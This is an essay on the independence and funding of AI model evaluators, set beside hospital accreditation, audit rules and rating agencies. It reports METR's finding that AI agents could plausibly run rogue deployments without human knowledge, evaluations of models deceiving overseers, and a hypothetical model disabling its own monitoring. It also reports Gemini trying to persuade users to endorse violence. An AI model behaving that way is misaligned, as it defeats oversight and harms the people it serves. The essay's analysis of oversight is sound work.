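American hospitals that want to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, can either pay a private accreditor to inspect them or have a state agency do it. Most choose an accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, a nonprofit with long-standing ties to hospital and doctors' associations. In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Miranda Lam, Ashish Jha and colleagues compared outcomes for more than four million patients aged 65 and over at about 4,400 hospitals.

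Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that a state agency had inspected. The difference was not statistically significant by the study's own threshold. The death rate after surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, but patients rated their experience there slightly lower.

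Patients could learn very little from the accreditor's certificate about where they were more likely to survive. This doesn't show that inspection is useless, because the study had no uninspected hospitals for comparison. Hospitals also weren't randomly assigned to inspectors, so other differences between the hospitals may have hidden an effect. An AI evaluator's certificate could be equally uninformative, and it would take longer to find out, because nobody yet counts the harm done by AI models as carefully as hospitals count deaths.

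### The conditions evaluators have asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, a group of evaluators and researchers published an open letter on the terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

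The letter asks developers to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. Each developer should admit several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The developer could remove material to protect interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property, but only within a time limit. The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report, and for the same access as senior employees doing comparable work.

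An industry-run body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have trouble meeting the condition on governance. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled its board, its staff could not serve as embedded evaluators at those companies under the letter's terms. If the authority only certified outside auditors, those auditors could meet the condition themselves. But a developer that disliked an auditor might press the authority to withdraw the auditor's certificate, and the auditor would lose its work at every member company. A board with a majority from outside the industry, like FINRA's, would reduce this risk.

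Supporters of an industry body can reasonably reply that developers would give it better access. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be as close to the work as senior staff and as independent as outsiders, but developers may give less access to evaluators that are more independent. Many of the signatories also run evaluation organisations, and their condition would keep out a well-funded competitor. But the risk they describe did occur at Gujarat's plants, and an evaluator whose directors work for the companies it tests would be even less independent than Gujarat's auditors were.

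The letter has no rule against a developer paying for its own evaluation, and no rule about evaluators' investors. These omissions matter because the leading evaluators get their funding in very different ways.

### METR, Apollo Research and Vals AI

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office fund it. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes extensive use of free access to their models. It also refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees or made at their direction (METR's *Why donate?*).

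METR has reportedly secured about $71 million in commitments, but its funding pages list donors without a total. They also don't explain who appoints METR's directors. Its president, Chris Painter, says METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public has no vote. If the directors choose their own successors, as they do at many American charities, METR's independence depends on the judgement of a few people and on donors who could stop giving.

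Donors may also have interests of their own. METR thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. There is no sign that this has influenced METR's work, and a gift from a trader is very different from a payment by Anthropic. However, METR's rule covers developers' employees but not their investors, and that gap may grow now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares.

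METR's record on publishing is encouraging. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and see non-public information. According to METR (2026), each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR's conclusion was uncomfortable for all four, because it found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

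However, confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. Developers would probably not share such models without a rule like this. But if a developer ended an evaluation early because it disliked the results, the public might never learn that the evaluation had begun.

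Apollo Research started in 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, an American charity that handled its money and legal affairs. It tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Under its agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will work inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can publish its methods, its conclusions and a list of the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI removes confidential evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

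A stricter rule covers what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the information was.

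Vals AI is a company with shareholders. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that it was set up in 2024 and has raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Investors in such a company normally elect at least some of its directors, and they expect it to grow. Vals AI's revenue is up eightfold on 2025, and its staff has grown from 8 to 25.

Developers pay Vals to test their models on work such as law, finance and programming. Vals co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying to take the SAT, an American university entrance exam. But the most important safeguard in that system is that universities decide which exams they accept, so a student gains nothing by paying for an easier one. A developer, by contrast, can choose its tester and, unless its contract requires publication, keep a bad score private.

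Vals has a reason to be accurate, because businesses use its results to choose between models and would stop trusting a tester that praised everything. It also keeps its questions secret. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in AI developers, including Mistral and xAI, and so may profit when their models do well. Krishnan signed the evaluators' letter in a personal capacity. Vals could probably meet the letter's terms as long as its fees don't depend on the scores and it doesn't sell developers anything else important.

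### Epoch AI's undisclosed sponsor

An evaluator without shareholders can also damage its reputation by keeping a funder secret. In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that it had commissioned from mathematicians and kept private. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

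Around the time of o3's launch, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians had not known whom they were working for. OpenAI also owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

After strong criticism in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. Epoch published the terms of the arrangement and prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also tested models itself, and that April it found that the public version of o3 scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a somewhat different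 set of problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But readers could weigh these explanations only because a second organisation had run the test and they knew who had paid for it.

A clause in Epoch's contract caused the problem, and a shareholder-owned company could have signed the same clause. Epoch's ban on distributing profits was irrelevant because nobody took a profit. Epoch would have avoided most of the criticism by refusing any contract that hid a funder's name or gave the funder the answers.

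### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on people inside a developer to tell them where to look. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the company's internal records of the attack.

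OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the misconduct went beyond what the three had described in public and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* later reported that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear.

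The researchers deny leaking anything. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only a verbal explanation, which was that the problem lay in how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. All three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

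Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has since spoken of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, and the disappearing messages may have contained evidence that would have helped one side or the other. Both accounts could also be partly true. The suspected leak concerned a feature of the Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to follow. Such a feature is a valuable trade secret, but a safety evaluator would also want to know about it. A researcher who discussed it with an evaluator might have done good safety work and broken a company rule at the same time.

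Anthropic has set a similar limit. In October it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. METR had far less access when it described its arrangements with developers as informal. But Anthropic told its employees not to share certain categories of information that it considered too likely to leak, including model architectures. Without knowing how a model is built, an evaluator may struggle to judge whether anyone can monitor the model.

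The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it appointed METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. But Mowshowitz thought the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from an earlier pilot.

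Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" is harder to dismiss. An employee who had seen three colleagues lose their jobs, for whatever reason, might answer an assessor's questions very cautiously. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to company managers, but it does not cover conversations with a private evaluator. Developers could remove much of the fear by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with each evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal connected with those discussions.

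### The next job

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs staff who understand how frontier models are trained, so it must compete directly with the developers for them. She has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised the money to pay them.

Developers can pay much more than universities and charities. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) notes that professors of philosophy, political science and economics in the United States have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim thinks access may tempt outside experts even more than money, because they can't study the most advanced systems anywhere else. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may soften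 a report without being asked to, and may not notice doing it.

American law addresses a similar problem in accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. AI evaluators could require staff to wait a year before joining a company they had examined, and pay them during that year. If five people left an evaluator for such jobs each year, paying them $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million, which an organisation with a budget of $20 million could afford. The rule might make hiring harder, though, because some good researchers would refuse to agree to it.

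### What happens after a bad report

The table compares four ways to fund evaluators.

| Funding | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who can cut its income? | Who controls access to models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer, at renewal | The developer |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | The developer |
| Membership fees | The shared evaluation body | Members, by leaving | Members, under the body's rules |
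| Compulsory levy with assigned evaluators | A public agency, at random | The legislature or a regulator | The law |

The differences are easiest to see when an evaluator finds a serious problem. For example, a developer might plan to release a model in two weeks when the evaluator discovers that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring to finish a task. A proper fix would take three months.

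Suppose an evaluator contracts directly with four clients, each of which pays it $5 million a year. It reports a fault in one client's model. That developer disputes the method, asks for redactions and releases the model on time. When the contract ends, the developer hires another evaluator. The first evaluator loses a quarter of its income, and the other three clients now see it as difficult to work with. It could have avoided this by describing the fault as rare and recommending further study.

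Credit rating agencies seem to respond to this kind of pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. An AI evaluator could ask for a five-year contract, payment in advance and a firm right to publish. These terms would protect it well in the first year, but less so by the fifth, when it would want another contract.

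A developer can't cut off the income of an evaluator funded by philanthropy, so the evaluator can publish without risking its staff's salaries. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was recommending a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it had reason to present the work favourably, but the case is a good example of a developer fixing a fault found by an outsider it did not pay.

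FAR.AI could test Gemini without Google's help because Gemini was already available to the public. In the example, the model is unreleased, and the developer can end the evaluation and decline to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator funded by philanthropy would keep its funding but have no model to test. The developer could also ignore the fault, unless customers, journalists or a government reacted to the report.

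Suppose the evaluator belongs to a body whose members are five developers, each paying a fifth of its costs in membership fees. If the members vote on whether to publish a report on one member's model, the other four might prefer to keep it private because their own models may be next. They might also vote to publish a weak finding, because they would gain customers if a rival had to delay a release. The body would do better to give members no vote and publish every report after 30 days, with directors from outside the industry deciding on redactions. A developer could still resign over a report. The body could cover the missing fees from a reserve, but it would lose access to that developer's models and have no way to replace it.

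**Compulsory levy with assigned evaluators.** This option is the closest of the four to the Gujarat experiment. A public agency collects a levy from every developer, much as America's audit regulator does from listed companies, and assigns the evaluator at random. The evaluator sends its report to the agency and the developer on the same day. If the developer objects, the agency has a second evaluator repeat the tests on a stored copy of the model. The first evaluator's income next year depends on whether its findings hold up. With $150 million a year, the agency could buy 20 evaluations at $5 million each, repeat four of them in full, and have $30 million left to run the system and train new evaluators.

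Assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the experiment's first year. Perhaps only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model thoroughly, and a random draw might give the job to one with the wrong skills. The agency would probably have to draw from a short list for each type of risk. It would also have to set security standards that developers could trust, because they would be giving people they had not chosen access to their most valuable systems. Even if an evaluator honestly reported a serious problem, the agency could delay the model's release only if the law allowed it.

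Developers could adopt part of this design without waiting for a law. They could pay into a fund held by a company without shareholders, whose directors they didn't appoint, and let that company assign evaluators and recheck a fifth of their work. That would satisfy the evaluators' condition on governance and remove the reward for leniency. But after a bad report, a developer could still leave the fund, or stay and release the model anyway.
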